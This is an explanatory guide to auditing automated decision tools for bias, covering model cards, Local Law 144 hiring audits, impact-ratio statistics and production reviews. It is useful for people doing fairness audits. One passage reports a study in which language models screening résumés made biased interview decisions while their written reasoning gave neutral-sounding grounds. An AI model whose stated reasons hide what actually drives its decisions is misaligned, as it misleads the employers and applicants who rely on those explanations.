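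Finally it looks at which groups the paper compared. "No significant difference" refers to men and women. The paper's opening table gives the number of Black patients, but the paper reports no results for them. Even a non-significant gap for 40 Black patients would have been weak support, because a 10-point gap could easily go undetected in a sample that small. The missing figures are sometimes in an appendix, so it is worth checking there.

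The paper provides almost no evidence about this hospital's risk, even if it is excellent research and its reviewers did their job well.

### Why a good result elsewhere may not carry over

Even if a test covered the right version, use and groups, it took place somewhere else, so its results may not hold at the deployer's site. A well-known example is Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, meaning a test on patients outside the data used to develop it. Across 38,455 hospital stays, they measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic's own documents reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

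At the alert setting studied, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis, and staff had already recognised and treated many of those patients. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged just 183 (7%) whom clinicians had not treated promptly.

Those figures describe a model that Epic has since replaced, and they are not broken down by race. A later meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, found that Epic's tools performed differently from site to site. In response, an Epic spokesperson told Vaidya that the current sepsis model can adjust to local conditions and that an independent study across four health systems, published in 2026, had validated it. Epic objected that most of the studies in the meta-analysis had tested its first-generation models, but it agreed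 that such tools benefit from local validation and said it gives customers the same advice. A hospital has to check which model it is running before it relies on either the 2021 or the 2026 result.

Several ordinary differences between hospitals can change a result, including a gap between groups, without any change to the software.

**Population.** Suppose the flagging tool catches 90% of very ill patients and 50% of moderately ill ones, whatever their race. At the vendor's test sites, half the high-need patients in each racial group were very ill and half were moderately ill, so sensitivity was 70% for both groups. At the buyer's hospital, half the high-need white patients are very ill but only a quarter of the high-need Black patients are, perhaps because a local clinic refers Black patients earlier. Sensitivity there would be 70% for white patients and 60% for Black patients, a gap of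 10 points, even though the vendor accurately reported no gap at its test sites.

**Prevalence** is how common the condition is. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 80% and wrongly flags 10% of patients without high need. At a hospital where 200 in every 1,000 patients have high need, it flags 160 of them and 80 others, so two in three flags are correct. At a second hospital, where only 50 in every 1,000 have high need, it flags 40 of them and 95 others, so fewer than one in three flags is correct. The tool's sensitivity is the same at both hospitals, but nurses at the second may learn to ignore the flags.

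**Threshold.** The invented card reports a 5-point gap in sensitivity at a cut-off of 70, but the hospital has set its cut-off at 60 to catch more patients. If 8% of high-need Black patients and 15% of high-need white patients score between 60 and 70, the lower cut-off raises sensitivity from 70% to 78% for Black patients and from 75% to 90% for white patients, which widens the gap to 12 points.

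Vendors usually test a model's scores but not the workflow that follows them. At one hospital a nurse may phone every flagged patient twice, while at another the flag appears on a screen that busy doctors close without reading. A model card therefore can't show who will receive care at either hospital.

A hiring experiment shows how much the setting can affect a model's bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to decide which job applicants to interview. They used real résumés from information technology and changed details such as the name, so that otherwise identical applicants appeared to differ in race or sex. In the simple version, where the prompt also told the model not to discriminate, the models showed little bias, which is a result a vendor would want to report on a model card.

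The researchers then made the task more realistic by adding a company name, a location and text about company culture from public careers pages, and in some tests an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10%. They kept the warnings against discrimination. Interview rates now differed by up to 12%, and every gap favoured Black over white candidates or women over men. An employer that tested only for bias against Black applicants or women would have missed these gaps.

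Removing names from the résumés did not fully solve the problem. When Karvonen and Marks replaced them with membership of a college's alumni network, models could still infer race from the college, such as Howard, a historically Black university, or Georgetown, a mostly white one. The colleges may also differ in prestige, which makes this result harder to attribute to race alone. The bias was not visible in the models' written reasoning, which gave neutral-sounding grounds for biased decisions. The experiment included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken, so the 12% is not a forecast for a tool bought today. An employer should still ask whether the vendor's test used prompts like the employer's own, including its selection rule.

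*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points to the same problem with general-purpose models that anyone can download. It cites research that found a significant gap between the performance that providers claimed and the performance users got when they ran the models themselves.

### What an evaluation report should disclose

A card summarises a test, and readers need to know how the testers worked. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a separate set of disclosures for this, based on 25 earlier works and interviews with ten experts. The card can be its own document or a section of an existing one. It covers six subjects, which the hospital can use as questions about the consultancy's report on version 3.0:

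| Subject | What the consultancy would disclose |
|---|---|
| Auditors | Their expertise and track record |
| Scope | The version and use they tested, and what kind of change would make the result obsolete |
| Method | How they ran the test and why its measure fits the risk |
| Access and resources | Whether they ran the tool themselves, and how much time and money they had |
| Integrity | How the vendor chose them and what it paid |
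| Review | Who checked the work, and how a reader can report an error |

Throughout, the auditors should also justify their choices and state their limitations and assumptions, such as treating high medical costs as high need.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, giving each topic 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The reports averaged 1.25 on scope and 1.15 on method, but only 0.35 on access and 0.15 on integrity. Twelve reports described the auditors' expertise, and three described their background. So readers could usually learn what the auditors tested, but not who paid them or how much access they had.

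The scores are the researchers' own judgements about a small sample, and none of the reports concerned a hospital tool. They measure how much a report discloses, not the quality of the work it describes. A report that disclosed and justified a lack of outside review would get full marks for that subject. An audit card therefore gives the hospital a better chance of recognising a poor test, but doesn't improve the test itself. Auditors can withhold some details for confidentiality, and the proposal suggests visible redactions so that the reader can see something is missing.

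### What the hospital can record

The flagging tool's card supports a statement such as "By 3 March the vendor knew that, among patients with at least a year of records who were later admitted, version 3.2 had flagged 70% of Black patients and 75% of white patients at a cut-off of 70." It does not support the hospital's claim, which uses a different cut-off and a different definition of high need, and includes patients with shorter records.

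The card is also evidence that the hospital had notice of a possible gap from the day the card arrived, so filing it without following up could leave the hospital worse placed than if the vendor had sent nothing. The file entry should therefore record who read the card, what differences they found and what test the hospital will run on its own patients as a result.

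## Carrying out an internal bias audit

The hospital's planned test on its own patients is an internal bias audit. The steps come in much the same order for any tool. The deployer settles which claim to test, collects records, finds out which group each person belongs to, and runs the tool with the settings it uses in practice. It then compares the groups, works out how much chance could have affected the comparison, and notes who is missing from the figures.

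These steps are easiest to follow in hiring, because New York City law sets out a procedure and researchers have examined the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the law bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within one year of its use. The audit compares candidates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. An independent auditor must carry it out, and the employer must publish a summary. A deployer not covered by the law can have its own analyst follow the same steps.

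### The claim and the records

Suppose a retailer uses a purchased tool to screen applications for sales jobs, advancing some applicants to an interview and rejecting the rest. Before its analyst opens the data, the retailer writes down its claim: "Over the year to June, the current version advanced applicants from group B at no less than four-fifths of the rate for group A." (A and B are two racial groups.) The written plan also lists the jobs and stores the analyst will check separately, and the rules for handling duplicate or incomplete applications.

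The records need to cover everyone the tool screened, as well as the applications it could not read. An HR department may keep full files only on the people it interviewed, and an audit of those files would miss the applicants the tool rejected. A full year of records is better than a single summer's, because more students apply in summer. The analyst notes how many applications arrived and how many remain after each step, so that a reader can account for those that dropped out.

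The vendor often holds these records. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts on the New York law between July and December 2023. One said that getting vendors to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles to complying, and two others said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had kept them from getting data they needed. The law puts its duties on the employer alone, so an employer without audit rights in its contract has to persuade the vendor to help.

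Local Law 144 generally requires an audit to use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use on candidates, according to the law firm Seyfarth. There are two exceptions. Employers may pool their records with those of other employers who use the same tool, and an auditor may use test data if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. Both exceptions are needed because a shop with 30 applicants can't measure much and one that has just bought the tool has no records. But pooled data mix employers with different jobs and cut-offs, so the retailer could publish a good pooled result even if its own applicants contributed very little of the data.

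*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of these audits. The researchers spent hundreds of hours searching for everything employers, vendors and auditors had published under the law up to early November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers could not tell which the other 9% used. Some of the test data were worthless. In one case a random-number function generated the applicants' scores, so the audit could not show whether the real tool was biased. In another, every group had the same selection rate.

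### Finding out who belongs to which group

The most reliable way to learn an applicant's race or sex is to ask on a voluntary form that recruiters never see. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that some clients collected no data on ethnicity or gender "because it's sensitive" and then concluded that their tools could not be biased. Another client had no gender data and assumed a 50/50 split because that is roughly the split in the national population. An audit can't use an assumed split because it has to match each person's group to that person's result.

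A deployer that lacks self-reported demographic data can sometimes estimate it. A common method uses a person's surname and address to look up what share of people with that surname in that neighbourhood belong to each racial or ethnic group. New York City's rules prohibit inferred data in bias audits, though Groves and colleagues heard that some auditors infer race and gender from names anyway. New York State's guidance to insurers accepts statistical inference, so a deployer has to check which rule applies to it.

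Estimates of group membership tend to understate the gap between groups. Suppose the retailer's tool advances 30% of group A and 20% of group B, a ratio of 0.67. Everyone the estimating software places in group A belongs there, but a quarter of the people it places in group B belong to group A. If those mistakes are unrelated to how the tool treats people, the measured rate for group B is 22.5% and the ratio rises to 0.75. Estimates can also exaggerate the gap. A tool that reacts to names will treat people with names typical of group B worse than the rest of the group, and the software most easily recognises those same people. Where some applicants stated their group, the analyst can calculate the ratio for them from both their answers and the estimates, and compare the results.

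### Running the tool as the retailer uses it

If the vendor replaced the model in March, the year's records cover two versions. The analyst can report the two periods separately, which leaves fewer people in each, or rerun the older applications through the current version.

A rerun needs the retailer's own settings, including its cut-off and the job descriptions the tool compares applications against. Tools built on language models may score the same application differently from one run to the next, so it is worth running a sample several times and recording the spread of scores.

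Published audits often lack basic information about the tool and its use. Gerchick and colleagues found 13 pairs of audit reports from 2023 and 2024, but without version numbers they could not tell whether a change in a ratio reflected a change in the tool. They could not identify the job in 62% of the 116 audits, or the date the employer first used the tool in 86%, although the law requires that date.

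### Calculating the impact ratio

For a tool that selects people, the audit starts with the selection rate, which here is the share of each group that the tool advances. The retailer's records show 300 selected of 1,000 in group A, or 30%, and 27 of 120 in group B, or 22.5%. The impact ratio divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate:

impact ratio for group B = 22.5% ÷ 30% = 0.75

The usual test is the four-fifths rule in US federal guidelines on employee selection, under which enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The retailer's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold. But the rule is not the legal definition of discrimination, and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called it "merely a rule of thumb". An employer can still lose a discrimination case with a ratio above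 0.8, and may be able to justify its selection method if the ratio is lower.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit finds a ratio of 0.4 can publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws still apply. The retailer's minimum of 0.8 is therefore its own choice, taken from the federal guidelines.

A ratio of selection rates is also poor at detecting disparities when nearly everyone passes. If a tool advances 96% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.94, which is close to parity, but the tool rejects the second group two and a half times as often as the first.

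Tools that give scores need a different calculation because there may be no single point at which someone passes. The city's rule uses a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for everyone in the data. An employer's own cut-off may be far from the median. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people in group A, of whom 504 are above the median, and 200 in group B, of whom 96 are. The scoring rates are 50.4% and 48%, and the ratio is 0.95. But the employer interviews only the top 120, of whom 110 are from group A and ten from group B. At that cut-off the rates are 11% and 5%, and the ratio is 0.45. Gerchick and colleagues recommend comparing groups across the whole range of scores. An employer that knows its own cut-off should at least add the ratio at that point.

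Auditors have disagreed about which groups can serve as the comparison. If every group is compared with the one that has the highest rate, no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits in the study contained one that did, mostly because of this disagreement. Auditors had a reason not to always use the group with the highest rate, which may be very small. If six people in a group of ten happen to succeed, their 60% becomes the standard, and a group of 1,000 with a rate of 30% appears to suffer severe discrimination.

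### How much chance could explain

The retailer's ratio of 0.75 depends on very few people. If the tool had advanced two more applicants from group B, the ratio would have been 0.81. A confidence interval shows this uncertainty by giving the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, given the sample size.

The standard method for a ratio works with its logarithm, because a ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. First comes the standard error, which measures how much the logarithm would typically vary by chance:

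standard error = √(1/27 − 1/120 + 1/300 − 1/1,000) = 0.176

The four fractions use the number selected and the total number in group B, then the same two numbers for group A. The largest is 1/27, so most of the uncertainty comes from the small number selected in group B. The ends of the 95% interval are

0.75 × e^(−1.96 × 0.176) = 0.53 and 0.75 × e^(1.96 × 0.176) = 1.06

The figure 1.96 comes from the normal curve, where 95% of the area lies within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. With ten times as many people and the same selection rates, the standard error falls to 0.056 and the interval becomes much narrower.

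| | 1,120 applicants | 11,200 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Group A selected | 300 of 1,000 | 3,000 of 10,000 |
| Group B selected | 27 of 120 | 270 of 1,200 |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 95% interval | 0.53 to 1.06 | 0.67 to 0.84 |
| What the retailer can say | Group B did worse this year, but chance could explain the difference | The tool selects group B at a lower rate, and chance is an unlikely explanation |
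| What it can't say | The tool treats the groups alike, or the tool puts group B at a disadvantage | The true ratio is at least 0.8, or the true ratio is below 0.8 |

Neither result supports the retailer's claim that the ratio is at least 0.8. A vendor might accurately describe the smaller audit as finding "no statistically significant difference", but the same data are compatible with the tool selecting group B at little more than half the rate of group A. Even the larger audit can't establish whether the ratio is above or below the four-fifths threshold. That would take nearly 29 times the original number of applicants if the measured ratio stayed at 0.75. Even a statistically significant difference could come from differences in the applicants' experience rather than from the tool.

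The retailer could have foreseen most of this before the audit began. Even if the tool had selected exactly 30% of both groups, with 36 of 120 in group B, the interval would have run from 0.75 to 1.34, so an audit of this size could not have confirmed the claim. The retailer would have needed about 1,700 applicants in group A and 200 in group B to confirm it. The hospital's test has the same problem. If the flagging tool catches about 75% of high-need patients, the hospital needs nearly 600 high-need patients in each group to measure the gap to within 5 percentage points.

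If an employer counted every applicant in the past year, its selection rates for that year have no sampling uncertainty. The retailer's tool did select group B at 0.75 times the rate of group A. But last year's 120 applicants are a small sample for estimating how the tool treats people in general or will treat next year's applicants.

### Whom the figures leave out

Suppose that another 40 applicants did not state their race, and that the tool advanced ten of them. The 0.75 ignores all 40. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how much such people could matter by imagining that they all belong to one group. If *x* people are missing, the true selection rate for a group lies between

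selected ÷ (applicants + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

For group B the limits are 27 of 160 and 67 of 160, which give impact ratios of 0.56 and 1.40. The retailer can narrow this range because it knows that the tool advanced ten of the 40 applicants who left the form blank. The ratio is lowest, at 0.59, if the ten were all in group A and the 30 rejected applicants were all in group B. It is highest, at 0.98, if the ten were all in group B and the 30 were all in group A. Hiring on a larger scale would not narrow the range further if the same proportion of people left the form blank.

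In 83% of the published audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and several audits lacked it for far more applicants than they had it for. Most reported ratios were above 0.8, but 70% could have been below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this is unlikely in practice. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

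The city lets auditors exclude a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary gives the reason, the number of applicants and their selection or scoring rate. If the retailer had 15 applicants from a group C and the tool advanced two, it could leave out their ratio. This is statistically defensible, since the ratio of 0.44 would have an interval from about 0.12 to 1.6, but the same groups are likely to be excluded every year. In the published audits, these were often "Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander" and "American Indian or Alaska Native". The retailer can combine several years of records for group C, or have someone read the 13 rejected applications.

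### What became of New York's audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. They found audit reports from only 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool meets this test, so two companies could buy identical software and reach opposite answers. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't tell a breach from an exemption.

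Published audit results may not be representative of unpublished ones, because an employer with a poor ratio has a reason not to publish it. Fines for ignoring the law could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination claim can cost much more. The 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues gathered contained 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. In the larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are compatible because a single audit can report many ratios, one for each combination of race and sex. Some low ratios will occur by chance. If a tool selected people from every group at the same underlying rate of 30%, a group of 120 would still have a ratio below 0.8 relative to a group of 1,000 about one time in twelve.

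The city did little to check compliance with the law. In June 2025, DCWP Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council that the agency was not an expert on artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received few complaints about the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). That December, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the law's first two years that gave reason to doubt that few complaints meant few problems. The Comptroller's staff had called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had also reviewed published audits from 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

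Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells such audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 possible breaches concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to involve the city's technology office and to ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to look for breaches that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all 17.

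WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) says the department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, has more money and staff, and counts algorithmic decisions among the department's early interests. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

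### How an audit can pass and still mislead

An average can hide a problem in one job or at one site, as it could if the retailer also hired for its warehouse and reported a single figure for both kinds of work.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 200 of 400 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.83 |
| Office | 120 of 600 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.50 |
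| Both together | 320 of 1,000 (32%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0.91 |

When the data are combined, group B appears to do slightly better than group A, but in the office the tool advances group B's members half as often as group A's. Pooling data from several employers can hide a gap in the same way, and a reader of the pooled audit cannot separate the employers' data. Gerchick and colleagues noticed identical results in audits posted by different companies, and it was often impossible to tell how much of a particular employer's data an audit contained.

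A system can also pass because the analyst chose the data or the measure after seeing the results. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that official guidance on choosing data was so loose that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but said they would never do it. The same auditor objected to the rule that compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate. Older practice fixes the protected group before anyone sees the data, whereas under the city's rule the comparison depends on the outcome, which weakens the statistics. The retailer's signed plan gives some protection against choices made after the fact. If the analyst departs from the plan for a good reason, the file should contain the results of both the planned and the revised analysis.

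The hardest case to spot is a tool that treats groups alike because it can't judge anyone. A program that advanced 30% of applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1 in any large audit. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested eight AI platforms on résumé screening, first for racial and gender bias and then for the ability to assess a candidate's competence. Some models showed bias. Some of those that had seemed unbiased were matching superficial keywords and could not properly evaluate candidates. Webster calls their apparent fairness an "illusion of neutrality" and recommends testing competence and bias together.

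One commenter in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* warned the city that an audit made up only of impact ratios ignores whether the scores are valid, and would probably mislead. As a simple check on validity, the retailer can write pairs of applications for the same job, one from a plainly suitable candidate and one from a plainly unsuitable one who uses the right vocabulary, and see how often the tool prefers the suitable candidate. It should do this for applicants from each group, because a tool might assess suitability well in group A but rely on keywords in group B.

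### Auditing the tool or the vendor's assertions

Another kind of audit, the assertion-based audit, resembles an accountants' attestation engagement because the auditor checks the vendor's account of its own tests against documents and a list of criteria, then gives an opinion on that account. HackerRank, which sells coding tests that employers give to job applicants, has published an auditor's opinion of this kind. An employer should not read such an opinion as a new measurement of how the product treats different groups.

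| | Audit of the tool | Audit of the vendor's assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The tool, or records of its decisions | The vendor's written account of its tests |
| The auditor's work | Calculates results by group | Checks the account against evidence and criteria |
| What a good result supports | "On these records, the ratio was 0.91" | "The vendor tested the tool as it says it did" |
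| What it can miss | A gap in a job or group outside the records | A wide gap that the vendor reported accurately |

The last entry is there because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. A vendor can truthfully assert that it calculated its ratios as the rule requires, and an auditor can properly agree, even if one of the ratios is 0.5. The employer therefore has to check the ratios as well as the auditor's opinion.

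Checking assertions can still catch a vendor that invented a test or left out half its data, which the retailer could hardly detect from outside. But the auditor's opinion depends on the criteria. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor who declared that tools had "passed" various standards, including in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool in any respect. Vendors may have kept the failures private, but either way a reader can't tell how hard it was to pass.

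### Making an inside audit believable

To a regulator, the retailer's audit is a self-assessment, like the hospital's test, and carries less weight than an outsider's audit. Groves and colleagues learned that some early audits under the New York law were done in-house, with employers arguing that another department of the same company counted as independent. That argument is unlikely to persuade a regulator, and the retailer would do better to call its audit internal and make it easy to check.

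A sceptic will mainly suspect that the analyst ran several tests and reported only the best result. To address this, the retailer can lodge the dated plan with someone outside the company, such as its external accountants, before the analyst gets the data. The analyst also keeps a log of every run, including abandoned ones. With a frozen copy of the records and code, an outsider can then reproduce the figures and check whether the result holds under other reasonable choices.

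The outsider can also test the audit. They take a copy of the data, change some of group B's results so that its selection rate is half that of group A, and give the copy to the analyst without saying what they changed. If the analyst's method misses this gap, nobody should rely on the method when it finds no gap in the real data.

The report should also include the counts for each group, as the hospital asks its vendor to do, so that readers can calculate the interval themselves.

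DLA Piper advises employers to consider having outside counsel review their existing audits under legal privilege, which can keep the findings confidential. This is a sensible way to look for faults, but an employer can't easily keep a review secret and also rely on it as proof. If it discloses a favourable review, it may have to disclose related ones too. The retailer should decide before it starts whether it wants private advice or evidence to show others. If it wants evidence, the analyst should write the review on the assumption that a regulator will read it.

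## Reviewing decisions made in production

The retailer's audit used records of real applicants, but it covered only whether the tool advanced or rejected them. A production review also covers what staff did with that result and what happened to the person afterwards. The hospital's claim is about six months of live use, so a production review is the evidence that can show whether it is true.

### What live use adds to a test

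Tests before launch usually run on tidy historical data. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that once a system is in use, the incoming data can shift, people can change their behaviour in response to it, and the correct answers may arrive late or never. The hospital's flagging tool runs overnight. If an outside laboratory sends its results two days late, the tool scores that laboratory's patients without them. In a test on last year's records, which are now complete, the same patients would get higher scores. If Black patients use that laboratory more often, the delay creates a racial gap that rerunning the tool on old records would not reveal.

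The people a system scores in production can also differ from those it was tested on. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a national child-welfare system in an unnamed Latin American country. The system uses data about 3.9 million children to give local offices a monthly list of those at highest risk. Its developers excluded 16- and 17-year-olds, and children with no information about their parents, from training and testing. The live system still scores these children, so none of the developers' test results apply to them.

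Settings also change. If the tool flags more patients in January than the nurses can phone, a manager may raise the cut-off from 60 to 70 for a few weeks without telling the analyst. Nurses skip some names on the list, and doctors refer patients the tool missed. A review can take account of all this only if somebody recorded it.

### What to record

The hospital keeps one line for each patient each time the tool runs.

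| Field | Example | What the hospital can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone eligible | All 12,000 adult patients, including those the tool could not score | Work out what share of a group the tool flagged |
| Score | 57 | See who narrowly missed a flag, or try out another cut-off |
| Version | 3.2 | Keep the results of two models apart |
| Threshold | 60 | Explain why a score of 65 led to a flag in December but not in January |
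| Human action | Nurse phoned twice, no answer | Tell the tool's errors from the staff's |
| Final decision | No place offered | Know who received extra care |
| Later outcome | Emergency admission seven weeks later | Check whether the tool missed someone who needed help |
| Group | Black, as stated by the patient | Compare groups at all |

Listing every eligible patient takes the most effort, because patients the tool never scored may not appear in its log. The hospital keeps race in a separate file that neither the tool nor the nurses can read, and the analyst joins that file to the other records for the review. Keeping logs for only the six months the EU's AI Act requires would not be enough here, because the hospital could already have deleted the first patients' scores by the time it knew how the last patients had fared.

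Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that belongs to the city council, illustrates the effects of not planning what to log. It finds candidates for employers by searching TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. *Applied and Filtered*, by Gemma Galdón-Clavell of the auditing company Eticas, traces this process through seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns it into search terms. The platform runs the search and returns a set of profiles. The analyst then picks a shortlist, and the employer interviews and hires.

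The agency had no record of the search terms, the candidates the platform left out, or the analysts' reasons for choosing one person over another. It also did not systematically collect the employers' decisions. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency did not log which filters they used, so it cannot find out whether an analyst excluded women from a search in 2019.

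### Comparing outcomes by group

In the simplest review, an analyst counts everyone eligible in each group and how many remain after each step of the decision process, then compares the groups' rates at each step and overall. The overall comparison alone can hide a gap at one step, because a later step may offset it.

Despite its poor records, Barcelona Activa had enough data for such a comparison. Galdón-Clavell analysed about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The process looked even overall, as women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked uneven, however, when she split them by type of job.

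| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

Women did as well as men for part-time and low-paid work but worse for other work. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3% of the men and 10.4% of the women. In 15 of 20 sectors, the agency also matched women to vacancies with lower minimum salaries than the vacancies it matched men to. The data included no candidates aged 55 and over, although people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may never have reached them, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when cleaning the data.

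The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also narrowed, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates fell from about 18% to 9% over the same period, perhaps because more people applied for each job. Halving everyone's rate would have cut the gap only to about 3.3 points, so something else must have changed too, but the data can't show what. An audit of 2017 alone would have given the agency very different results from an audit of 2022 alone.

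The significance tests for these figures treat each entry as a separate person, but one person can appear in many entries, so the audit probably understates the uncertainty. The data also lack candidates' skills and experience, so Galdón-Clavell says that the disparities can't be traced to the platform, the analysts or the mix of candidates. The agency can still use the figures to focus its investigation on how candidates are shortlisted for full-time and better-paid jobs.

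If the log includes what happened later, the analyst can compare errors as well as rates. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe Eticas's audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is getting worse. The developer supplied 2,874 records from one hospital. Each record included the patient's sex, age and ward, the model's estimate, the threshold, the resulting prediction, and whether the patient died in hospital, which was the outcome the model was meant to predict.

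The system is designed to over-predict deaths so that it misses fewer patients. It predicted that 31.2% of men would die, and 17.4% did. For women, the figures were 26.2% and 12.3%. Among patients aged 18 to 39, however, its warnings were right for 67.9% of the men it flagged and only 39.3% of the women. Its rate of missed deaths among women of that age was also 1.43 times the comparison group's. The auditors advised warning staff that the system underestimates the risk for these women.

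Results like these are hard to interpret because a warning can change the outcome it predicts. If a doctor acts on an alert and saves the patient, the log records a false alarm. A low share of correct warnings for young women could mean that the model predicts badly for them, or that staff saved more of them. This problem affects the missed deaths less, because nobody received a warning about those patients.

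### Reading a sample of cases

Counts show where a gap is but seldom explain it, so somebody has to read files to find the cause. Suppose the retailer's tool rejected 4,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B over a year. The retailer draws 100 rejections at random from each group and gives them to two experienced store managers, who review them separately.

The managers see the application and the job's written requirements. They don't see the tool's score, because a manager who knew that the tool had given someone 12 out of 100 would tend to look for reasons to agree. The analyst has also removed names and anything else that plainly reveals the applicant's group. Each manager records whether the applicant met the requirements. When they disagree, a third manager decides. The analyst reports how often that happened, because frequent disagreement means the requirements are too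 vague to judge the tool by.

Suppose the managers find that five of the 100 rejected applicants sampled from group A met the requirements, and 15 of the 100 from group B. Scaled up, the tool wrongly rejected about 200 people in group A and 150 in group B, or 5% and 15% of its rejections in each group. With samples this small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 18 percentage points. The managers also notice that nine of the 15 had gained their experience abroad, in shops whose names the tool may not recognise, which the retailer could not have learned from a table of selection rates.

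The sample has to be random for the scaling to work. Reading every complaint is also worthwhile because it may uncover a fault sooner, but people who complain are not typical of everyone the tool rejected. The retailer should keep the two sets of files apart and calculate rates only from the random sample.

### Changing one attribute

A reviewer can also take a real decision and ask whether it would have been different for someone of another sex, race or age. The test goes like this:

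1. Copy the inputs of a logged decision, and set the tool to the version and threshold in force that day.
2. Score the unchanged copy several times. This confirms the logged score and shows how much the score varies by itself.
3. Change one attribute, along with details that give it away, such as a first name, and leave the qualifications alone.
4. Score the changed copy.
5. Note how many points the score moved and whether it crossed the threshold.

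*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, which the independent researcher Jay Barach published in August 2026, describes a procedure for checking individual decisions made by hiring software. The procedure changes an applicant's sex, race and age together to the values for the groups that do better. In one example, this raised a rejected applicant's score from 28.1 to 66.3, enough to advance. The procedure also identifies the attributes responsible, but less reliably. The three it identified for this applicant account for about 21.5 points of the 38-point increase, because the explanation comes from a simplified copy of the scoring model.

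Barach had no access to a commercial hiring system, so he trained simple models on two public data sets, COMPAS and Adult. Adult consists of American census records, and he used an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for advancing to the next stage. Changing the attributes altered the decision for 8% of 14,653 test records from Adult. About 130 people, or 0.9%, had been turned down but would have advanced with the changed attributes.

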